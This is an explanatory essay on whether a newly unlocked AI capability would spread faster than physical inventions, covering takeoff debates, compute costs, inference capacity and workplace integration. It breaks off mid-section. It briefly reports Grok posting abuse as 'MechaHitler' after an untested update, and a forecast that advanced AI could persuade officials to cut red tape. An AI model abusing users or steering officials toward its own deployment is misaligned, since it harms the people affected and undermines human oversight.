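# Would a missing AI capability spread faster than physical inventions did?

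## The missing-piece argument and the steps between invention and widespread use

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new tool or method from its first users to the rest of a population. Economists and historians have studied it mainly through physical inventions such as electric power, which took decades to change how most people worked. Artificial intelligence (AI), including the large language models that produce text and computer code, is software that its owner can copy at almost no cost and offer to customers over the internet. Some people therefore expect that if AI gained an important ability it now lacks, that ability would spread far faster than any machine did. Others expect the usual delays, because a firm would still have to connect the system to its own records, check the work, satisfy regulators and pay for computing power.

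The first expectation often rests on a missing-piece argument, which holds that a system lacking one necessary part is worth little until the part arrives (the unlock), and then becomes worth much more at once. Powered flight is a good physical example. *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture Wilbur Wright gave to American engineers in 1901, divided the difficulties of building a flying machine into wings, engines, and balance and steering. Engineers had more or less solved the first two, he thought. An 8,000-pound machine had already lifted itself off the ground and run at 30 to 40 miles an hour, and it failed only because nobody could balance or steer it. Once someone worked that out, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He and his brother Orville flew a powered aeroplane two years later.

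Octave Chanute, the engineer who introduced Wright that evening, recalled that engineers who looked into flight used to conclude that the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. Fifteen years before the lecture, the lightest steam motor weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1901 the figure was 10, but there were still no aeroplanes because control was missing too. Supplying a missing part makes a system work only if it is the last one missing, and engineers could not have learned from progress on motors whether the motor was the last.

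People apply the argument to AI partly because of a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species are close relatives with broadly similar brains, yet only humans do science. According to the wiki entry *Missing gear for intelligence*, this comparison led to the idea that evolution added a single gear that made human intelligence much more general. A fairly ordinary part would have been enough if everything else was already in place. On this view, today's AI might be nearly complete.

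The missing-piece argument also has an economic version, which needs no theory of intelligence. The research group AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, gives the example of boats that improve steadily until one day they can reach the next island. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) An AI that goes from slightly worse than a human worker to slightly better might cross a similar threshold. AI Impacts doubts this, because workers differ in skill and jobs contain many tasks, so an AI overtakes people one task and one worker at a time. Developers will also spend heavily to cross a valuable threshold early, so the first product to cross it is much better but also much more expensive. The group calls this a theoretical argument, does not know how well supported it is,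 and treats the question as open.

### Arriving suddenly and spreading quickly

The best-known dispute over whether AI will have an unlock is between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of advanced AI. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a thing first because it is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would already be transforming the world. He therefore forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of the debate, Christiano gave the abrupt alternative about one chance in three.

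Yudkowsky answered that some of the most important inventions had no useful lesser version. No slightly worse atomic bomb came first as a warning, and the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly rather than adding wingspan to one that almost worked. He also relied heavily on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. AI companies, he argued, constantly try to make their products more useful, so they would already have made any easy change that made a product ten times better.

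That reply greatly weakens the chimpanzee comparison. It is less effective against the aeroplane example, because the aeroplane's inventors were trying as hard as they could to make something useful. Both men have a point about the aeroplane. Wright described how the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made some two thousand glider flights, a few of them covering more than 1,000 feet. Lilienthal's glider was the slightly worse version that came before the aeroplane, but nobody could use it to travel anywhere.

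The discussion so far concerns whether a capability arrives abruptly. The rest is only about how fast it spreads afterward, which is a separate question. Yudkowsky, for example, expects sudden leaps in what AI can do, but he also expects governments to take years to allow ordinary useful products such as self-driving cars onto the road. Conversely, an AI service could improve in small steps, with each step reaching all its users the same day.

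The size of the jump still has some effect on how fast a capability spreads. AI Impacts uses the example of a new audio player. Anyone can copy it onto every computer in the world, but people switch gradually because they already have a player that is nearly as good. Easy copying amplifies the effect of a large improvement but doesn't produce the improvement. If someone released human-level AI software into a world that had nothing close to it, the group thinks the software might spread to a lot of hardware fast. So people who believe in the missing piece have some reason to expect faster uptake than people who believe in gradual progress, because users would gain more by switching, though wanting to switch is only one of the conditions for using the software.

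Forecasters who ignore this separation can misunderstand each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction and checking, distinguishes three stages. A capability first exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, people build it into widely used products and workflows. Later still, it begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets or national security. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the third, so someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

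### The work that follows an unlock

Getting from the first working aeroplane to routine air travel took a long series of jobs that had little to do with the invention itself. Most physical inventions require a similar series of steps. Software seems to remove some of these steps, may shorten others and leaves the rest about the same.

| Step | Physical invention | AI delivered as software |
|---|---|---|
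| Making copies | A factory builds every unit | Removed, or nearly |
| Delivery | Ships, lorries, installation crews | Removed where users already have computers and a connection |
| Supporting infrastructure | Airfields, power lines, repair shops | Remains, as data centres, chips and electricity |
| Persuading buyers | The buyer risks a large sum on a new machine | A trial is cheap; trust in important work remains a hurdle |
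| Training users | Pilots and mechanics need long instruction | May shorten, since users can give instructions in plain language |
| Scrapping old equipment | Owners often wait until the old machine wears out | Mostly removed, though old software and records stay in use |
| Redesigning work | New layouts, jobs and schedules | May shorten; people disagree about how much |
| Legal permission | Safety approval and liability | Remains |

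Economists use the word "complements" for the other things a technology needs before it brings much benefit, such as skills, data, equipment and redesigned work. An unlock supplies the last missing part of the machine but may supply none of the complements. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their plants to suit them, which took decades.

The strongest argument that a missing AI capability would spread quickly is that software is easy to copy and deliver. Sarma and colleagues grant that the gaps between stages were long for electricity, but warn against assuming they will be as long for AI, since a company can distribute software almost instantly through the cloud (computers that a provider runs and customers use over the internet). They add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. This is still speculation,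 but it would let AI supply some of its own complements (the other things it needs to be useful), which no electric motor could do.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even if a new AI product is free and online from the first day, it will spread slowly because people need time to change their habits and workflows and to learn what can go wrong. Much of what an organisation knows exists only in its employees' heads, so each sector, and sometimes each firm, may have to go through its own trial and error, which limits how much one firm's experience can help the next. The strength of this argument depends on how much an AI can learn by itself. Some people expect a drop-in replacement, an AI system that takes over a worker's tasks using the same tools and instructions. If that were possible, firms could skip redesigning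 the work, which was the longest step in electrification.

Trust is harder to speed up. The same essay describes a tool from Epic, an American maker of hospital software, that was supposed to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of the signals in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness. Easy installation did not prevent these problems, and only use on real patients revealed them.

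Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk and insurance. They found that most still ran on simple methods that are decades old, and they give safety as a major reason. Mistakes in these fields can ruin someone's life, so the findings are weak evidence about how fast AI would spread in tasks like drafting routine letters.

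Computing power remains a constraint because an AI system uses some every time it does a task. Copying the program is nearly free; running it is not. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a theoretical paper, expresses the firm's choice as a comparison of costs. Take a task that needs one hour of human work at hourly wage *w*. An AI needs an amount of computing *k* (retries included), which the firm buys at price *p* and uses with efficiency *γ*. A person then spends *v* hours reviewing and correcting the result. The firm gives the task to AI when

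*pk/γ + wv ≤ w*, which is the same as *pk/γ ≤ (1 − v)w*.

Suppose the wage is $40 an hour and checking takes a quarter of an hour. The firm will use AI only if computing costs no more than $30. If checking takes three quarters of an hour, the limit drops to $10. In either case, the firm may sensibly decline to use an AI that can do the task.

Two other features of the model affect how fast a capability spreads. All firms share the same computing infrastructure, so heavy use by some can raise the price for others, even though one firm's copy of a program doesn't leave less for the next. The formula also covers only workflows that are already set up, so a firm that must first pay to integrate the system needs enough future savings to cover that cost too. The model shows how the costs interact but doesn't measure how large they are.

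### When the clock starts, and what it counts

Some of the disagreement about speed is about terminology. Adoption is one person's or organisation's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the spread of its use through a population over time. The adoption lag is the time between a technology first becoming available and a stated share of possible users using it. The imitation lag is the time between one firm introducing a product or capability and a rival introducing a comparable one. The two lags can differ widely for the same technology. For example, three competitors might match a new AI capability within months while most of their customers don't use it for years.

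Measuring an adoption lag requires a starting date, and even the aeroplane has no obvious one. History of Information's *Wilbur & Orville Wright Invent the Motorized Airplane* dates the invention to a span from September 1901, the month of Wilbur's lecture, to May 1906, with the first flight of the Wright Flyer on 17 December 1903 in between. Choosing a date is at least as awkward for AI. The lag could start when a capability first works in a laboratory, when customers can buy it, or when it works reliably enough for a cautious firm to depend on it. The last of these gives the shortest lag, but it leaves out the period when the technology was available and people were right not to rely on it.

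How spread is measured matters even more. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% within three years of theirs. By that measure AI spread much faster. But most of these people used it rarely, and the survey estimated that people used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A personal computer was also a large purchase, while a chatbot cost little or nothing to try. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, depending on the measure, generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer.

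Reasonable measures of how many firms use AI also differ by more than a factor of two. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. The share of firms where any workers use AI in their tasks is 23%, or 41% weighted by employment. Some employees use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it, and some firms have adopted it without their workers using it for tasks.

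The effect on output is a third measure, and it usually comes after access and regular use. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, finds that a growing number of small studies show real productivity gains from generative AI, but that these gains are not yet clear in figures for the whole economy. One possible reason is that researchers often tell participants to use the tool and train them on it, while ordinary workers may get neither the instruction nor the training.

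A fair comparison between AI and physical inventions needs the same measure for both, which is hard to find. Sales are a decent stand-in for regular use of expensive machines such as tractors, because people rarely buy one without intending to use it. But people can open a free account with an AI service and seldom use it. Counts of users will therefore tend to make AI look faster to spread than earlier machines, even if people put both to serious work at the same rate.

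## Near-free copying, cloud delivery and the cost of running a model

Training a large AI model costs a great deal, but the result is a set of files containing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone who holds these files can copy them, whereas a tractor company has to buy steel and pay workers for every tractor it sells. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the whole model is one terabyte. That fits on an ordinary hard disk, and a 10-gigabit connection can carry it to another data centre in about 13 minutes.

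Most people also use AI through the cloud, so the provider can swap in a better model without asking anyone to install anything. Because the copies are identical, a customer who has tested one has more or less tested them all. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a version of this argument to Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Patel said that an employer who hires a person may pick a bad one, but can hire as many copies of a vetted model as it likes. He added that a new copy can read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and share what other copies know. Firms put up with the trouble of hiring people because people are useful, so he suspects that talk of slow diffusion is mostly an excuse for things AI can't do yet.

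Amodei disagreed in part. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, and described the pace as "extremely fast, but not instant". His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which a developer can set up very easily. Even so, individual developers and start-ups adopt such products many months before a large food distributor does, because the distributor's legal, security and compliance staff must approve them first.

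### From trained weights to a user's screen

Delivering a model to users takes few steps. Engineers copy the weights to one or more data centres, where software loads them into the memory of a group of specialised chips, since a large model usually doesn't fit on one. When someone types a question, the app sends it over the internet to the provider's servers. A company's own program sends its requests through an API (application programming interface), which is a fixed address and format for requests. The servers check the account and its usage limit, then pass the request to a group of chips with room for it. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token appears on the user's screen as it arrives.

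To replace the model, engineers load the new weights onto some of the servers, send those servers a small share of the requests, watch for faults and then move the rest of the requests over. They can do this within a day if nothing goes wrong. The customer's program keeps calling the same address. Some business customers prefer to stay on a fixed version so that the system's behaviour doesn't change until they choose to switch. Everyone else gets the new capability at once, though a person who only asks for help with emails may not notice it.

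Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download a model and run it themselves. Several companies can also host the same model and compete on price, so users depend less on a single provider. Whoever runs the model still needs suitable chips.

### How many copies can run at once

A running copy of a model takes up computing power that nobody else can use at that moment. The number that can run together is

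*N = C / c*,

where *C* is the computing power available for running models and *c* is the power that one copy needs. A "copy" here means one stream of work. A group of chips can hold the weights once and serve many users side by side, so the scarce thing is the computing and not the weights.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) for running models in 2025. That would let GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate, based on the number of ChatGPT messages at about 4,000 tokens each, came to 20 trillion.

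At 20 trillion tokens a day, or about 230 million a second, 2.3 million copies could run at once if each wrote 100 tokens a second. The same computing power can handle many more short chatbot answers than tasks done by agents, which are AI systems that work through a long task by themselves, using software tools and checking results as they go.

| | Chatbot answer | Agent working for eight hours |
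|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 4,000 | 2.9 million |
| Time it occupies one copy | 40 seconds | 8 hours |
| Copies running at once | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |
| Number completed in a day | 5 billion | 7 million |

Computing capacity for five billion answers a day is enough for 500 million people to ask ten questions each. If a missing capability arrived that made agents dependable for a full working day, and all 500 million people wanted such an agent, the new model could reach them by the next morning. But the same capacity would let only about one person in 70 use it for a full shift.

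These numbers are illustrative, and the real ones are very uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 needed between 0.8 million and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a working day, and its 90% range for the number of "digital workers" OpenAI could run was 400,000 to about 300 million. Few people would want an agent running all day, and agents could use some of the capacity that is idle at night, when people use chatbots less. Still, an eight-hour shift is so much longer than a 40-second answer that most reasonable changes to the inputs leave some shortage.

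### Falling prices and rising bills

A company that trains a model pays for training once and can spread the cost over more customers as it grows. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that serving more users doesn't dilute the inference cost, which is the cost of the computing used for each task. But the cost of any given capability has been falling quickly, and the speed of that decline matters a lot for how fast a new capability could spread.

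Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running models on three tests: difficult science questions, competition mathematics and real software bugs. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. The main estimate for software uses only 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. The estimates cover only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. When the team included every model, prices for science and mathematics fell a little over half as fast.

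Prices fell much faster for stronger models. On the science questions, the price of scoring in the highest band fell about 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. A capability that is expensive when it first appears may therefore get cheaper especially fast. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better methods, and smaller falls to better chips and competition between providers.

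Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The two trends are compatible because the best models are often larger and write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the best result costs ten times as much. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. About half of the measured progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending, but the share was much smaller for mathematics and software.

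An analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that harder tasks are not getting more expensive for AI relative to people. It used data from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI can complete, to compare the cost of AI with the cost of a person doing the same task. Across successive leading models, the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not risen for the longest tasks each model could complete half the time. The ratio was also no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones, and capping the AI's spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in the length of tasks AI could complete. A long task that uses millions of tokens is therefore not necessarily uneconomic, since a person would also take a long time over it. However, the ratio counts only successful attempts, and a firm also pays for failed attempts and for identifying them.

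Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in prices. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on many tests, then calculated how the list price per token changed for a constant level of capability. That price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). Providers hardly changed the prices of existing models, and the fall came from new models that were more capable at a similar price. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, and there was none from January to July 2026.

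Zhu's figure is uncertain. Results on six of the ten tests that link older models to newer ones suggested that some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six tests cut the estimated fall to about 29% a year, with an interval that includes zero. Zhu also withdrew an earlier result on the price of a completed task. The token counts behind it came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and Zhu concluded that they could not show whether the price had risen or fallen.

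Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cheapest model that reached a given test score and counted the cost of every token it used, while Zhu averaged the price per token across the models on sale. A firm wants the cheapest model that can do its task, so Gundlach and colleagues' approach is closer to what a firm would face. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest listings above two levels of capability, and their prices fell by only 37% and 57% a year. The studies also cover different periods, and the flat months of 2026 may mean that the fastest declines are over, though seven months is a short time to judge by.

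Under the cost comparison in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, the firm in the earlier example gives a $40 task to AI only if the computing costs $30 or less. Suppose the computing costs $300 when AI can first do the task, and that the price of a task falls as fast as the price of a token. If token prices fell tenfold a year, the firm would switch after one year. If they fell fivefold a year, it would switch after about 17 months, and if they fell 40% a year, after about four and a half years.

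### Signs that computing is short

A fall in price doesn't guarantee enough computing to meet demand. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, when it could do the work at all, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. At such prices, firms would want to hand over every task the AI could manage, and the provider would have to build more capacity, raise prices or ration use. Higher prices would reduce automation, because if the price of computing doubled, the AI could use only half as much of it on a task before a person became cheaper. A task that needed $20 of computing would then cost $40 and go back to the worker in the example above.

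Demand has grown fast. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue rose from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025, and that the company added another few billion in January 2026. OpenAI's spending on computing rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later, according to Epoch AI. Revenue is not the same as computing used, but if demand grows tenfold in a year, capacity that only doubles can't keep up for long.

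Money doesn't appear to be the main obstacle. *Anthropic : 750 milliards de dollars pour le cloud*, in the French-language S2P Mag, relays a Wall Street Journal account of a leaked document that Anthropic had prepared for a possible share offering. The potential cloud contracts in it came to more than $750 billion, some still under negotiation, yet the company reportedly struggled to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell competing AI products. This is a second-hand report of a leak, but it fits with an August 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's newsletter, which argued from Anthropic's building programme that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI also wrote in a May 2026 overview of AI chips, which appears in its *Our latest work*, that demand for them continued to outstrip supply.

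Because computing costs money, customers face usage limits. When OpenAI changed its limits for GPT-6.2, it merged the allowances for ordinary chat and for Codex, its programming agent. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* describes a subscriber to the $20-a-month plan who used up a five-hour allowance by having ChatGPT analyse two files. Casual chat used far less of the allowance. *ChatGPTの利用枠が“異常な速さ”で減る？*, from the Japanese outlet ASCII, reports that another user complained in late October 2026 that the allowance was draining about 5.6 times faster than before. The cause was unclear, and OpenAI had blamed a similar problem in June on limits it had mistakenly applied to some accounts.

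Complaints from individual users are weak evidence of a chip shortage, and a company may tighten limits simply to lose less money. Elon Musk gave this reason for cutting the allowance on Grok Bot, an AI agent. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* quotes him as saying that the cost of serving it was "unsustainably high relative to revenue". A chip shortage and high running costs have a similar effect on spread, though. Users already had the agent, with nothing to install, but the provider still had to restrict how much they used it.

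### Building data centres instead of individual machines

Each new user of a physical invention has to wait for a factory to make another unit, and most units then stand idle much of the time, as a tractor does in months without field work. With AI, many users share the same chips, so a chip that drafts letters for an office in the morning can check code for another company in the afternoon. This largely removes the need to make a unit for each user, but data centres have to be built instead. IFP, an American policy institute, says the basic unit of AI computing has grown from a single chip to an entire data centre, which it calls an industrial-scale undertaking.

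One advantage of sharing over tractors is that a better method of running a model gets more work out of chips already in place. If engineers halve the computing a task needs, every data centre that adopts the method can do twice as many tasks on the same chips. In the earlier example, if better methods brought a threefold gain each year and capacity doubled each year, the supply of agents would grow sixfold a year, and all 500 million people could have a full-time agent in a little under two and a half years. That would be very fast by the standards of physical machines, though far from overnight.

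The other advantage is that owners can move chips to more valuable uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI computing at about 20 million H100 equivalents, more than 40 times what OpenAI had for running models in the 2025 estimate. If all of it ran agents as efficiently as in the example, it could support nearly 300 million eight-hour shifts a day. Much of the stock is busy with training, research and other services, so owners wouldn't switch all of it to agents. But if a capability were valuable enough, companies offering it could outbid some of the current users much sooner than anyone could build a new data center.

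AI is therefore likely to spread faster than physical inventions when each use needs little computing, as with a more accurate short answer, or when spare chips or chips diverted from other uses can meet the demand. A model that answered better with the same number of tokens could reach every existing user at no extra running cost. This advantage shrinks when each use takes hours of computing and many kinds of user want it at once. Tractors and telephones mostly came from different factories, but lawyers, programmers and accountants who want AI agents would all compete for the same chips. Adding capacity also takes time, because a new data centre needs land, chips and a large supply of electricity.

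How much this delays a new capability depends on when it arrives. Airport networks were built after the aeroplane was invented, but technology companies are already building data centres for AI that doesn't exist yet. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts spending by the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion this year, roughly 2% of US output. An October 2026 piece in Epoch AI's newsletter argued that the build-out could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and possibly more than there is work for. If the missing capability arrived after most of that construction was finished, a shortage of computing power might delay it very little. If it arrived tomorrow, providers would probably have to ration it, and the customers who could pay most would get it first.

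## Whether an AI worker could fit into existing jobs without redesign

A firm that can buy all the computing power it wants still has to decide what the AI will do, which records it may read and who will work with it. Earlier machines often fitted badly into existing workplaces. According to the 2024 essay *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, the best way to run an early factory on steam was to use the engine to pump water upstream, so that more flowed over the factory's water wheel. The engine fitted the old layout, but factories got much more from steam after decades of improvements to the engine.

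A drop-in replacement would avoid this problem, because firms already know how to bring in new employees and might bring in an AI in much the same way.

### An AI that starts work like a new employee

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "drop-in remote worker" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's main model, to a clever recruit who had arrived five minutes ago. He thought three things were missing:

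- The model knew nothing about the firm. It might learn by reading the firm's documents and messages, as a recruit does in the first month.
- It couldn't think for long. He estimated that GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be equivalent to months.
- It couldn't use a computer as a person does, by joining video calls, sending emails and working in the firm's own programs.

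Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 already had most of the raw ability needed, so fairly small improvements might supply the rest. He also expected weaker models to need a lot of tedious integration work, and thought the drop-in worker might arrive before firms had finished that work. Suppose a firm needs three years to rebuild its software and training around today's models. If a drop-in worker arrives after two years and takes three months to set up, a firm that waited for it is ready nine months before one that started at once. The economic value of AI could then jump quite suddenly. On this view, the slow spread of today's models is weak evidence of how fast a better one would spread.

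He acknowledged that his forecasts were very uncertain and that regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law. The three missing parts have also arrived more gradually than the word "unlock" suggests. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. Amodei still named computer use as one of the obstacles to deployment, because it first had to become reliable enough.

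Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to a skilled immigrant. In a passage that Patel (2025) quotes approvingly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Byrnes writes that experienced, enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately and that "AGI will be able to do those things too". A commenter on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* pointed out that the choice of comparison greatly changes the forecast, since integration should take decades if AI is like a new technology, but years, months or even weeks if it is like an educated newcomer who looks for opportunities without help. The commenter added that nobody had built such an AI yet and that it would probably need a new type of learning algorithm.

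Another commenter doubted that typical immigrants integrate so quickly, since finding odd jobs is much easier than getting a senior post at a bank. The comparison is also imperfect because immigrants enter arrangements that employers built for people. Managers know roughly how far to trust a reference from a former boss, and courts know whom to hold responsible for a mistake. Firms have much less experience judging an AI.

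Some replacements happen overnight, though. In the same discussion, the owner of the website Gwern.net described wanting ornamental initial letters for his essays. He was pricing human artists, who might have required thousands of dollars and months of correspondence. Once AI image generators were good enough, he gave up on the artists that night. It helped that he was buying a finished picture, could judge it at a glance and lost little if it came out badly. Firms that buy illustrations or routine translations from outside could switch almost as easily. An employee is harder to replace when colleagues depend on small things the employee does that nobody has written down.

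### Patel's argument from slow uptake

Patel uses the same comparison with hiring to argue that blaming slow diffusion is an excuse, or "cope", for what AI can't do. He writes that models would spread incredibly quickly if they really were like people on a server. But firms outside software have made little use of them, so he concludes that the models can't yet do the work.

Patel illustrates the missing ability with a conversation between an AI researcher and a biologist. Part of the biologist's work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that a model could easily learn this, because image classification was a textbook problem. Patel thought this ignored the cost. Each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and building a separate training process for every such task wouldn't be worth the money, whereas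 a human assistant can learn from a few corrections. Similarly, Patel finds that models do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript for his podcast. He can't coach them as he would an employee, so he still hires people.

Patel also compared the revenue of AI companies with the wages of knowledge workers, which he put at tens of trillions of dollars a year. He wrote that the revenue was four orders of magnitude lower. He gave no source for either figure, and the gap looks too wide. A ten-thousandth of $10 trillion to $50 trillion is $1 billion to $5 billion, but Amodei put Anthropic's annualised revenue alone at about $10 billion at the start of 2026. In the interview, Patel used $50 trillion for all wages, so knowledge workers' wages must be lower. If they are $20 trillion and the whole industry earns $30 billion (both rough assumptions), wages are about 670 times revenue,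 which is closer to three orders of magnitude than four.

Even the smaller ratio may exaggerate how much work AI has left to take over. If AI charged a tenth of a person's wage, the assumed $30 billion in revenue would pay for work that would cost $300 billion if people did it, or 1.5% of the assumed wage bill. Doing all the work would bring in only $2 trillion, about 67 times the assumed revenue. However, some AI spending pays for things nobody would have hired a person to do, so AI would be doing less of the existing work than this estimate implies. More importantly, either missing ability or slow uptake could cause low revenue, so revenue alone can't show which is responsible.

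A better test is to compare customers who can buy the same model. Start-ups adopted Claude Code many months before large enterprises did, and missing ability can't explain that gap. Amodei described leaders who must decide that $50 million is worth spending, explain the decision to people two levels below them and plan how to roll the tool out to 3,000 developers. He sells the product, so he has a reason to blame customers' procedures, but his account fits what most people know of large companies.

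Such a delay is still too short to explain most of the revenue gap. If sales grow tenfold a year, a six-month delay for every customer cuts revenue only to about a third. So Patel is probably right that missing ability matters more, unless firms need far longer to reorganise their work than to buy the product.

Amodei expects some delay even with much stronger AI. He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He could stretch this to five years, though he doubts it would take that long. A data centre takes a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order computing before it knows how much it will sell. If it committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt. A provider that doubts how quickly customers will adopt a capability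 may therefore order less computing, which limits how quickly they can adopt it.

### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives reasons to expect much longer delays than Amodei expects. They divide the path from a new idea to its economic effects into the stages of invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products and applications. They accept that methods may improve suddenly, but argue that each later stage has its own speed limit.

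Invention can slow when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Innovation depends heavily on whether practice is safe. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but they took more than two decades because developers could expose them to harder conditions only as fast as safety allowed. Diffusion can happen only as fast as people and institutions can change, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades, as it did for electricity.

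These stages also feed back into one another, because developers learn what to fix from people who use the product. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, infers that each round of AI progress must wait until the previous one is widely deployed. As a possible exception, it suggests that companies can develop some skills, such as programming, mostly in the laboratory, and that an AI that became extremely good at them might gain general abilities useful elsewhere.

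Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against drop-in replacement applies even to a very capable AI. They write that anyone who has outsourced software development knows that saying exactly what you want is a surprisingly big part of the effort. A firm that hires an excellent contractor still has to do this. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and overseeing the results. If so, an AI could take over most of what a worker now does, and the firm would still have to reorganise the job around what remains.

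The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It objected first that the most aggressive adopters will determine the speed, while Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor needs meetings, a large payment, IT experts and training. But the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Language models are general and in some ways like people, so a professional can ask one for advice much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. Obvious failures don't always put users off either. In 2025, after an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people went on using it for factual questions.

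This is good evidence that AI can fit into existing jobs without redesign, but only as an assistant. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for problems is still doing the doctor's job. Informal use can spread fast partly because it changes so little about the work. The figures also count users rather than hours of use, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the comparison with personal computers.

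The group's second objection is that adoption across the whole economy matters less than adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already use their own newest models and face little regulation. If AI greatly accelerated their research, the group expects the resulting systems to help remove other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. This could all happen while most firms had barely changed, so the objection is about how much AI could matter before it spreads. The group concedes that uses requiring robots or rebuilt factories face more barriers.

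AI Futures Project also questions whether the speed limits are permanent. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so self-driving cars may have taken decades only because today's AI needs so much data to learn. An AI that could learn from as few examples as a person does would need less time at each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor can't rule this out from history, because no earlier technology could learn this way.

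### The parts of a job that stay slow

A calculation called Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a process. Suppose the process takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share *s* of it *k* times as fast. That share now takes *s/k*, and the remainder still takes 1 − *s*. The whole process therefore speeds up by

*1 / (1 − s + s/k)*.

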